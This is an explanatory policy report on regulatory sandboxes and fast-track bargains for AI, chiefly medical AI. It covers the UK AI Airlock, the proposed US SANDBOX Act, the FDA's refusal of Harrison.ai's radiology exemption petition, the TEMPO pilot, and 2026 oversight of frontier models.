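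A central body could deal with a product that falls under several regulators, but it would know less about each industry. The government also said some protections, including those for safety and consumers, would stay in place. Keeping these protections would limit the danger, but that may be hard to do in medicine, where most of the rules a company might want to relax exist to protect safety.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, already runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. It tests products against the current rules without waiving them, so taking part does not let companies enter the market with less evidence. Seven products, chosen from 51 applications, took part in its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. They included software that writes clinical notes, diagnoses cancer or detects rare eye diseases.

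MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) reports that controlled tests often failed to reproduce how a product performs in real use. It recommends planning monitoring early and designing premarket tests around the conditions in which people will use the product. This supports more oversight after release, but also better tests beforehand.

Human checks can also weaken over time. As software proves reliable, staff tend to trust it and check its results less closely. Suppose software makes a mistake in one case in 100, and a doctor catches nine of every ten mistakes during the first month. One patient in 1,000 is affected. If the doctor catches only half the mistakes a year later, five in 1,000 are affected, although the software has not changed. A premarket study lasting a few weeks would not detect this, and neither would monitoring of the software alone.

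Products built on large language models can also start behaving differently without a deliberate design change, and may start performing tasks the regulator never reviewed. The MHRA recommends clearer guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a company and its regulator agree in advance which updates the company may make without a new review. These plans cover changes the company intends, so unintended changes still need monitoring.

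The Airlock's lessons come from seven products that the regulator selected from volunteers, and partly from simulation workshops. They help identify what to monitor but cannot show how often medical AI harms patients. The Airlock also provided evidence to the UK's national commission on healthcare AI, which has proposed staged authorisation. The government has given the programme £1.2 million a year until 2029.

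On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth using in England's health service, opened a new round for mental health products. The charity Wellcome is funding the work, and companies can now apply. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

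Mental health chatbots are a hard case for a sandbox because many are already in wide use. The rules for medical devices cover only chatbots with a medical purpose. A company that calls its chatbot a wellbeing tool may not need permission to sell it, so it has little to gain from joining a sandbox. The companies that apply may therefore be the ones that already take safety most seriously.

### The SANDBOX Act: who decides and for how long

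The broadest of these schemes is still a proposal. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) on 10 September 2025. It would let companies request waivers from almost any federal regulation or guidance that affects a product with any AI component. Kraus points out that the scheme could not waive laws passed by Congress or override state laws.

A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which would have 14 days to send the application to the agencies that enforce the rules. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection. A company could therefore get a rule waived because the agency that enforces it had too few staff to respond in time.

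The company could also appeal a refusal, and OSTP's director would make the final decision. If the FDA refused a waiver because patients might get hurt, the director could decide that the company had dealt with the concern and approve the waiver anyway. The director could also propose waivers and overrule an agency that rejected them. OSTP advises the president on science and does not regulate any industry, so Nabil argues that it lacks the expertise for this role. He would have each regulator run a sandbox for its own field.

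Waivers would last two years, and companies could renew them up to four times, for a total of ten years. The whole program would run for twelve years, which Nabil mistakenly gives as the maximum for a waiver. The Senate bill would require the director to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the problem. The company would not have to show that its product was safe or useful.

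The SANDBOX Act's ten years is a long time for a test. Successful cancer drugs typically go from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit in about three years. Their makers must also run a confirmatory trial, and the Act has no equivalent requirement.

### The SANDBOX Act: what companies would owe

Companies would have 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. Drug makers, by comparison, get 15 days to report serious and unexpected reactions.

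But the 72 hours start when the incident happens, and a company may not know about it yet. If software misses a cancer, doctors might not discover it until more than a year later. The bill would work better if the 72 hours started when the company learned of the harm and if companies also had to look for harm, for example by checking a sample of results.

The bill may also leave out some kinds of financial harm. It defines a risk of economic damage as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Being wrongly refused a loan because of faulty software might not meet that definition. According to Kraus, the US Chamber of Commerce has also asked the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused credit. Without an explanation, applicants would find it harder to notice such a mistake.

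Companies would file reports 40 days after the waiver began, about 13 months in, and shortly before the two years ended. They would have to tell the public that the product was being tested and might not work as intended. The agreement could add safeguards, but the bill does not cap the number of users or require insurance.

The bill lets the director revoke a waiver if a company breaks its agreement and does not correct the problem within 30 days, or longer if the director allows it. It does not separately let the director revoke a waiver because a product turns out to be dangerous. An agency could ask for such a term in the agreement, but without one, a company that kept to its agreement could continue even as reports of harm came in. In the earlier worked example, monitoring helped only by removing bad products sooner.

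Consumers could still sue for their actual losses, but lawsuits would, as usual, be less effective when the harm is hard to trace or the company is small.

### The arguments over the SANDBOX Act

Cruz argues that old rules hold back useful AI and could let China take the lead. His office says the bill would give developers room to test and launch products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). He also denies that the bill would put companies above the law. The James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, quotes him as saying a sandbox "is not a free pass".

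Cruz's strongest argument is about old rules. Some transport regulations assume that a person is driving, which makes little sense for a driverless car. Delay can also do harm, and Cruz points to AI tools that help doctors treat strokes. But as Kraus notes, driverless cars may need new standards rather than none. The bill would let an agency attach new conditions to a waiver but would not require it to develop a better rule for everyone.

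*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the bill uses innovation as a pretext for removing federal rules on a scale that no earlier law has allowed. The bill's wording gives this some support, because its stated purposes are to encourage AI development, innovation, economic opportunities and jobs, with no mention of safety or of learning which rules work.

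The bill would also have OSTP send Congress an annual list of rules that Congress could repeal or amend through a faster procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. OSTP would have to explain why each waived rule should change, and do the same for rules that agencies had refused to waive, even if the reason was a danger to the public.

Other critics worry about favouritism. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, argues that a White House office could hand out exemptions as political favours. The bill makes this easier by not saying how to choose between applicants, though it partly addresses the problem by letting any company apply to use a waiver that the director proposed. That would be fairer to competitors, but it would also spread an untested waiver across a whole industry.

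The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In March 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced another bill, for a federal sandbox not limited to AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate in August to remove AI sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act, a digital assets bill.

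### Which schemes could reveal harm

To tell whether a sandbox harms people, outsiders need to know how many people used its products, how many were harmed, and how often the same harm happens outside it. The schemes differ in how much of this information they collect or publish.

| Scheme | What it relaxes | Information that could reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Utah legal sandbox | Limits on who may provide legal services | Public counts of services and complaints, now less detailed |
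| Utah AI office | Penalties under state rules | Depends on each agreement |
| Texas AI sandbox | State licences and other waived rules | Quarterly company reports to the state, and a yearly state report to lawmakers |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines for good-faith breaches | Yearly public reports or summaries that cover incidents |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Selected rules | Not yet settled |
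| UK AI Airlock | Nothing | Public reports on lessons learned |
| US SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Most federal regulations and guidance | Yearly report to Congress on harms and number of consumers affected |

Only Utah's legal sandbox has published both the number of services and the number of complaints. The SANDBOX Act would require OSTP to report how many consumers were affected but only to describe the harm, so it could comply without counting injuries. The EU's reports must cover incidents, but regulators cannot calculate an incident rate unless companies also disclose how many people took part.

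None of these schemes requires a comparison with similar products outside the sandbox. Adding one would take fairly little effort in some cases. For example, Utah could ask a sample of ordinary law firms to record complaints the same way sandbox providers do. This would give its Supreme Court a benchmark before it decides the legal sandbox's future in 2027.

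## Medical AI: one bargain refused, others under trial

A sandbox admits a product for a limited test. Some makers of medical software want a permanent arrangement that would let any company that meets set conditions skip a review in return for closer monitoring. The FDA has considered such arrangements since 2017.

### Vetting the company instead of the product

The agency's first attempt was the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. Under the plan, officials would examine how a company built, tested and monitored its software. A company that passed could sell low-risk software without a review of each product, and riskier software after a shorter review. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use.

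Pre-Cert ended in September 2022 without becoming a route to market. The FDA concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a scheme, because existing law has it judge devices rather than companies. The pilot also included too few companies and products to show whether a well-run company reliably makes good software.

In January 2021, the last month of the first Trump administration, officials proposed ending 510(k) review for whole classes of product, including AI that looks for disease in scans (AuntMinnie, *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*). Radiologists' groups objected, and the next administration dropped the plan. It was closer to deregulation than to a bargain, since it only removed the review.

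### What Harrison.ai proposed

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, petitioned the FDA for a conditional exemption. The petition covered software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, software that scores how suspicious an area looks, software that does both, and triage software that moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, these products account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

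To qualify, a company would need one earlier 510(k) clearance. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), a clearance for triage software would let a company sell more triage software without a new review. A clearance for any of the other three kinds would let it sell all three without a new review. Companies could still choose the ordinary 510(k) route, so this was a fast track in the sense used here.

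In exchange, the company would have to monitor its software in use under a written plan, put the instructions inside the program, and let hospitals export the software's results. Hospitals need those results to compare the software's findings with what later happened to patients. The company could sell only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users would have to be able to read scans without the software's help.

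The performance requirements would also stay in force, so a company would still have to test its software before selling it. But it would choose the tests and judge the results itself, without first showing them to the FDA.

### The company's case

Harrison.ai argued that American patients were missing out on software already in use elsewhere. Its products can look for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray or other scan. Its nine U.S. clearances cover 13 findings or conditions. At that rate, clearing 100 findings would take about 70 applications.

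Much of the cost comes from the studies the FDA expects, in which a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the software. If 15 radiologists each read 300 scans twice, studying one finding would take 9,000 readings, and studying 100 findings separately would take 900,000. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes Harrison.ai's argument that the exemption would let companies test many findings together, which is closer to how radiologists work.

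According to the petition, as Carey describes it in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, companies respond to the cost by selling pared-down products in the American market. Quibim, another maker of radiology AI, made the same complaint in its comments, saying that American doctors get tools for isolated tasks but not more complete ones.

This is a real drawback of premarket review, and it is easy to overlook because there is no record of findings that companies never submitted. Harrison.ai's reply to the eventual refusal, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, suggests that the FDA track how often companies shrink a product in response to the agency's feedback. That would be worth doing whichever side is right. Review was protecting patients if the software detected most of the dropped findings badly, but it was keeping out something useful if the software detected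 them well.

The evidence that patients suffer from the gap is weaker. Harrison.ai says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia, and points to a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. But low use could have other causes, such as how insurers pay for scans. A product's availability in Europe also does not show that it works well everywhere. The mammography software that missed a third of cancers on Philips machines in the Swiss study was permitted in Europe.

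### What radiologists wanted in exchange

In its comments, the American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 doctors and medical physicists, set out how the exemption would have to change. It neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it.

The most important change was that companies would have to work with an independent national registry, which would monitor each product by comparing its performance across hospitals. Companies could sell only to sites that had agreed by contract to send in data. The public would also get a summary of each product, its monitoring plan and the results. The main public source on such software is now the summary that the FDA publishes with each 510(k) clearance, which exempt products would not have.

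The college also wanted audits of companies' monitoring, some at random, and a confidential file on each product that the FDA could read without an inspection. It offered its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example of what it wanted. The college therefore has an interest in the outcome, though the case for an outside registry does not depend on who runs it.

Some of the college's members feared that hospitals would take over the FDA's work without being paid for it. American insurers don't pay separately for checking or monitoring AI. Large hospitals might absorb the cost, but small practices would have to rely on what the manufacturer told them.

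A rough calculation shows why a small practice could do little alone. Suppose it takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and a radiologist rechecks 2% of them, at three minutes each. That takes a manageable 20 hours a year for one product. But if the finding of interest appears on one scan in 100, the 400 rechecked scans will include only about four cases, too few to tell whether the software is any good. A hundred such practices that pooled their results would have about 400 cases, enough to measure accuracy well.

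The college also worried that companies could game the entry rule by seeking an easy first clearance to unlock the exemption for something harder. It therefore proposed that the earlier clearance should be for the same type of device, with similar technology and the same kind of scan. Experience with flat chest X-rays, for instance, would not count towards software that reads three-dimensional CT scans.

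### Opponents and rival companies

Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America argued that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or misplacing an urgent scan in the queue. RSNA (2026) added that monitoring systems for AI devices are still underdeveloped, so removing premarket review would leave almost no independent checks on the product. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, said the current framework was filtering out weak algorithms.

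Companies were divided. Lunit, which supported the petition, said repeated reviews add less and less to safety when the manufacturer is experienced. It also saw an advantage in stopping "unproven manufacturers" from entering the market indiscriminately. RevealDx, which had obtained a clearance that February, asked the FDA to reject the whole idea because nobody had established that monitoring works for such products.

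Both companies' positions are hard to separate from their commercial interests. The exemption would have let established companies add products quickly, while newcomers still needed a full 510(k) review for their first. That could have widened the established companies' lead. In Rogers's study of devices that moved to a lighter class, the least experienced firms increased their output most, and this entry rule would have excluded those firms from the exemption.

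### The FDA's refusal, reason by reason

If the FDA had not answered the petition within 180 days of receiving it, the exemption would have taken effect automatically, around 20 April 2026. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company would also get relief if an agency did not respond, but it would be a temporary waiver rather than a permanent change to the rules. The FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter on 1 April, and Carey reported the agency's reasons in detail.

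One 510(k) clearance does not show that the company's methods were good, or that they would suit a different disease, which requires different data and a different way of establishing who is really ill. The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable, because the two need different tests.

This is a convincing answer to the rule Harrison.ai proposed, but less so to the American College of Radiology's narrower version, which would require the earlier clearance to be for a closely related product. The FDA said the petitioner had supplied no evidence that one clearance predicts success with the next product. However, the agency itself holds the relevant records, and could compare the faults it finds in companies' first applications with those in their fifth.

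The FDA looked at several years of submissions for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every one on hold, stopping the review until the company answered its questions. Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software.

Accounts of this figure differ. Carey says it covered products that the FDA eventually cleared, and that every case involved problems with performance testing or results. Harrison.ai says it covered all submissions filed, most of which had testing problems. The company also draws the opposite conclusion, that if nobody meets a standard on the first attempt, the standard itself may be at fault.

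A rate of 100% does not settle the argument, because either careless companies or unclear FDA expectations could produce it. But it is evidence against the claim that an experienced company's next application needs no checking. How much the checking achieved depends on what happened during the holds. Patients gained little from the delay if companies mostly supplied missing paperwork, but if companies withdrew claims that their data did not support, the reviews were catching errors that the exemption would have let through.

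**Users cannot always see errors.** When the FDA decides whether to exempt a type of device, it considers whether users would readily notice a harmful change in how the device works. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would notice because they review the same images the software analyzes, or that routine testing would reveal the change. The FDA replied that nobody might know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

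The FDA's objection is sound for individual patients because, as in the earlier example of a doubling in missed cancers, each miss looks like one of the expected ones. The objection is weaker against a version with an outside registry, since monitoring across many hospitals could still detect the pattern. But the FDA's criterion is whether someone would notice the change "before causing harm", according to the Federal Register, and a registry can detect the problem only by counting cancers already missed. Taken literally, the criterion leaves little room for any exemption that relies on monitoring to catch dangerous faults, however good the monitoring is.

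**The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate manufacturers' monitoring plans.** Each manufacturer would have assessed its own product's risk and decided how much monitoring was proportionate. A company that suspected problems with its software could have written a plan that was unlikely to find them.

This was probably the most serious flaw in the petition, but also the easiest to fix. The FDA could approve each plan before sale, which would take less work than reviewing a full application. It could also write one standard plan for each type of product, which would make the results comparable between companies.

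Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the FDA also argued it could not legally grant the exemption. The petitioners had argued that it could, citing partial exemptions the agency issued in 2018 and its power to require monitoring for this class of device. If the FDA is right about the law, better conditions would not have saved the petition, and a scheme of this kind would need Congress to act, as Pre-Cert did.

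### Change control plans

The FDA suggested that companies could get some of what they wanted through predetermined change control plans, which let them make agreed updates without a new review. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in the same 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval. The plan, which a company submits with its application, describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve before release.

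The hypothetical maker of mammogram software could use such a plan to improve the software's results on Philips machines. The plan might allow the company to retrain the software on more Philips scans and release the new version only if it caught at least 85% of cancers on a fixed set of test scans and raised no more false alarms than the old one.

This arrangement keeps premarket review but moves some of it earlier, so the FDA reviews a method of updating the software instead of every update. It works best for changes a company can foresee and test on stored scans. It would do little for a company that wanted to add dozens of new findings, since a plan generally has to stay within the product's original purpose. Harrison.ai similarly complained that the plans do not reduce the demand for costly studies.

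The company has asked the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead of studies with radiologists. The American College of Radiology was open to this for products whose users can read scans unaided. Such tests are cheaper and can cover far more scans, but they cannot show how a radiologist behaves when the software is wrong. A radiologist who trusts the software too much might overlook an unmarked tumour that they would have found without it.

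Harrison.ai also wants regulators to give more weight to data from other countries, where its software has been in use for years. That could help if hospitals there recorded both the software's findings and what the patient turned out to have. Without both records, regulators may learn very little from millions of scans, just as European doctors learned little about stents from years of using them.

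RSNA would make change control plans mandatory. It also wants to let doctors report problems directly to the FDA, because a hospital may run several companies' products at once and no single company can see how they interact. Companies would have to publish a history of every version and keep old versions available, so hospitals could check whether an update had caused a problem.

### TEMPO: selling first, applying later

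While the FDA was considering the petition, it was setting up a different bargain for digital devices that help people manage chronic illnesses. In December 2025 it announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a scheme that began in July 2026, in which Medicare pays healthcare organisations according to whether their patients improve.

A company in TEMPO can supply its device to ACCESS patients before the FDA has authorised it. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets out who may apply. The company must be based in the United States. Its device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, must not pose a potential for serious risk, and must not already have authorisation for the use in question. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas:

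- early heart, kidney and metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure, obesity and prediabetes
- established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as diabetes
- chronic muscle, bone or joint pain
- depression and anxiety

The FDA may agree not to enforce several rules for these companies, including premarket authorisation, the rules for studies of unapproved devices, and its own requirements for informed consent and ethics board review. *Access Unlocked Part 2*, from the law and consulting firm Manatt, says that organisations in ACCESS must still obtain enhanced consent from any patient who uses a TEMPO device.

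Before choosing a company, the FDA may ask for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. It also suggests that the company send a plan for limiting risks and collecting data, with performance goals, a method of analysis and a schedule for interim reports, perhaps every six months. The company is expected to apply for ordinary authorisation eventually, using what it has learned. Officials can read the plan before admitting the company, which answers the FDA's complaint that nobody would have reviewed Harrison.ai's monitoring plans.

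The legal basis also differs. Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to change the rule, whereas under TEMPO the agency keeps the rule and promises not to enforce it. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) treats this approach as familiar. Enforcement discretion lets the FDA start without an act of Congress, but a later administration could end the scheme just as easily.

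It also gives the FDA a strong position if a product performs poorly. A drug with accelerated approval stays approved until the agency completes a withdrawal, which took 30 months for Makena, so the company benefits from delay. A TEMPO device has no approval to withdraw. If the agency starts enforcing the rule again, the company has to stop offering the device for that use until it obtains authorisation, so delay would harm the company.

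That advantage depends on the FDA being willing to act. The agency discusses a timetable with each company, but in its published answers it sets no common deadline for applying and does not explain what happens if a company misses its date. By then, patients might rely on the device, and officials might find it hard to end a treatment that seemed to be helping.

### The first four companies

The FDA announced the first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Dexcom will combine sensor readings with AI advice to help people monitor their metabolism and to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

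| Company | Product | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose data with AI advice | People with or at risk of prediabetes or type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | Phone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults with moderate depression or anxiety |

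Limbic's product is the boldest of these. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says it believes the product is the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge under such a pilot. In August the agency still had no formal guidance for such devices. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*) that existing rules predate the technology.

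It is debatable whether all four products meet the condition that a device must not pose a potential for serious risk. A wrong dose of blood pressure medicine can make an older person faint and fall, and some people with significant depression become suicidal. The FDA may reason that clinicians supervise the treatment and that excluding certain patients limits the danger. SonderMind's app, for example, is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reported. But a patient's condition can change after treatment starts, so these exclusions help only if someone keeps checking patients for these conditions.

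The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for these uses, so selection does not mean that the agency thinks a product works. Patients and investors may not notice the distinction, as with admission to a sandbox. Dexcom (2026) told investors that taking part advances its "regulatory pathway", which is reasonable because the data could support a later application.

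### What the TEMPO data could show

The pilot will measure patients' health, which Harrison.ai's scheme might not have done. Whether those measurements show that a device works depends on what the FDA compares them with.

Blood pressure, for example, varies from day to day, and patients tend to join a programme after a high reading. Suppose 1,000 patients join with an average of 155. Their average might be 149 on a second measurement even if nobody has treated them, because some of the first readings were unusually high. A company could then report a fall of 6 points for a device that did nothing. The same problem arises with depression, since people often seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved somewhat anyway.

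The FDA's list of useful information includes performance goals and a statistical plan, but not a comparison group. Each company might create one fairly cheaply by randomly choosing half of its patients to start at once and the other half to start three months later, then comparing the two groups at the end of the three months. Patients in ACCESS whose clinics do not use the device could also serve as a comparison, though they might differ in other ways.

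Medicare's payments strengthen the case for a comparison group. Organisations in ACCESS earn more when patients improve, which gives them an incentive to find treatments that work, but also to prefer patients who are likely to get better without help. A TEMPO company can itself be one of these organisations, in which case the data it collects would help determine both its income and its future authorisation.

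Rare harms will be harder to detect. If an AI therapist dangerously mishandles one patient in 5,000 and 2,000 patients use it during the pilot, there is about a two-thirds chance that no such case will occur. Fierce Healthcare reports that by taking part, Limbic could reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries, but the number of users should be far smaller because only those with depression or anxiety who join ACCESS can use the product. If a device records every conversation, reviewers would learn more by reading a sample for near misses than by waiting for injuries.

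### Competition for places

Law firms presented TEMPO to their clients as a competitive opportunity. McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert, *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* (2026), claimed in its heading that a race for access was on and highlighted the follow-up that early applicants could expect. Mondaq's *FDA drives digital health forward with pilot program for chronic condition devices* suggests that earlier market entry could reshape competition and change what the FDA expects before authorising such devices.

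These predictions come from firms that sell advice on the subject, and the first months showed little sign of a rush to market. The FDA started accepting expressions of interest in January 2026 and had filled four of about 40 places by late August. More companies may have applied, since the agency announces only those it selects, but the limit on places had not yet kept anyone out.

Companies that already have FDA authorisation gain little from TEMPO, because a device authorised for the use in question is not eligible. They may have spent years and millions of dollars on their applications, and now have to compete for ACCESS patients with rivals that have not applied. They keep one important advantage, because a TEMPO company may offer its device for that use only within ACCESS.

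The restriction also makes the pilot easier for other companies to refuse. In the two-firm game, a firm follows its rival when falling behind would hurt it more than the oversight would. If ACCESS patients make up a tenth of a company's potential customers, it risks only a small part of its business by staying out. The pressure to join would be much greater if the company sold mainly to older people, or if private insurers copied Medicare's scheme and accepted TEMPO devices too.

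The Harrison.ai petition therefore favoured firms that had already been through review, whereas TEMPO favours those that have not. A fast track for newcomers may bring in more new ideas, but it could also lead a company to postpone its application in the hope of getting a place.

### Learner plates for medical AI

In September 2026, the UK's national commission on healthcare AI proposed a form of staged authorisation known as the "L-plate" approach, after the sign learner drivers display on their cars.

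An approach like this might have suited Harrison.ai's software. Suppose a company wants to add a finding that appears on one chest X-ray in 100. It could start at ten hospitals that each take 20,000 chest X-rays a year. Radiologists there would first read every scan without seeing the software's answer. The hospitals would collect 200 cases of the finding in about five weeks. If the software did well, the regulator could let more hospitals use it.

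For a finding that appears on one X-ray in 10,000, the same hospitals would need ten years to collect 200 cases. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, use stored scans from many countries, or keep the product at the learner stage for that finding. Software that looks for 100 findings would probably need a separate decision for each group of them, which would bring back some of the paperwork Harrison.ai wanted to avoid.

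### The refused and accepted bargains compared

| Term | Harrison.ai petition (refused) | TEMPO (under way) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Any company with one earlier clearance for a related product | Up to about 40 US companies that the FDA selects, with lower-risk devices not yet authorised for that use |
| Which check the regulator gives up | 510(k) review, waived permanently | Premarket authorisation, deferred, along with some rules on studies |
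| What evidence the company owes | Monitoring under its own plan, with no later application | Data from use, then an application on a timetable agreed with the FDA |
| Who watches the product | The company, with FDA inspections and whatever checks hospitals can afford | The company, which reports to the FDA |
| What happens if it fails | Ordinary recalls and enforcement | The FDA can enforce the premarket rule again, but has set no common deadline |

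TEMPO is the stronger bargain on most of these terms, but neither scheme requires an independent check of the company's data. The American College of Radiology's registry would have provided one for radiology, but TEMPO has no published equivalent.

TEMPO's terms also require more work from the regulator. If 40 companies report every six months, the FDA will receive 80 reports a year, which a small team could read closely. The agency cleared about 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If that many products entered on similar terms every year and each was supervised for three years, the FDA would be supervising about 765 at once and would have to read roughly 1,500 reports a year.

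## Proposed bargains for frontier AI models

The law normally requires companies to get authorisation before supplying devices, so the FDA could let the TEMPO companies supply them without it. *Frontier AI models* are the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Neither the United States nor the European Union makes developers get approval before releasing one. With no approval requirement to relax, a government that wants closer oversight has to offer developers something else, such as protection from lawsuits or relief from other laws.

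### Where the law stands in December 2026

President Trump set out the federal approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq.

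Within two weeks, the government had forced two models off the market. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version open to the public. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, even those living in the United States. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter limits.

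OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Twelve days later the government cleared a general launch.

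The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass. These groups disagree about much else, which gives the description some weight.

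An analysis on the legal website Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no basis in statute. But export law gave the government much the same power.

The administration finished its framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. The NSA's deputy director wants access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what developers must do or what they get in return.

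Under the American arrangement, a developer delays its launch instead of getting to market faster, and gains mainly a better chance of avoiding a government order. Even that benefit is uncertain, because Anthropic said officials had tested Fable and assured the company that it was safe before the government imposed the export controls. The pressure to take part comes from the government, whereas firms in the two-firm game joined a scheme because they feared a rival's head start.

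The EU's AI Act does not require approval for these models either. Developers of the most powerful ones must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before that, it relied on cooperation. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed at the start of June that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos.

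### A short form for harmless systems

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, proposed a model bill that would create the missing approval stage and a fast-track exemption from it. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, for training, for holding a model's weights and for deployment. Some developers could instead fill in a form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of eligible technologies include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators.

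The AI commentator thezvi (2024) objected in *RTFB* that the choice should depend mainly on what a system can do, and less on its developer's intended use. A company could describe a very capable general model as a fraud detector, and the regulator would have only two pages to judge the claim by.

The short form is also more like a risk tier than a bargain in the sense used here. The developer gets less paperwork because its system looks harmless, and does not promise extra evidence in return. The bill did contain a duty that could have been attached to the form. Developers of "medium-concern" systems would have had to test them every month, and stop training and report to the agency if the scores rose too high.

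For everyone else, approval would depend on scores for factors such as the applicant's reputation and its ability to forecast what its model could do. thezvi worried that this system would favour insiders and that companies could not predict the outcome. A company gains more from describing its product as eligible for the short form when the full permit is less predictable.

### Protection from lawsuits

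A government can also offer developers some protection from lawsuits. The idea builds on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some harm. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those results. The government would check their work and could take away their licences.

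SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme. A developer certified by an approved private body would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, has since promoted similar certifiers under the name "independent verification organisations".

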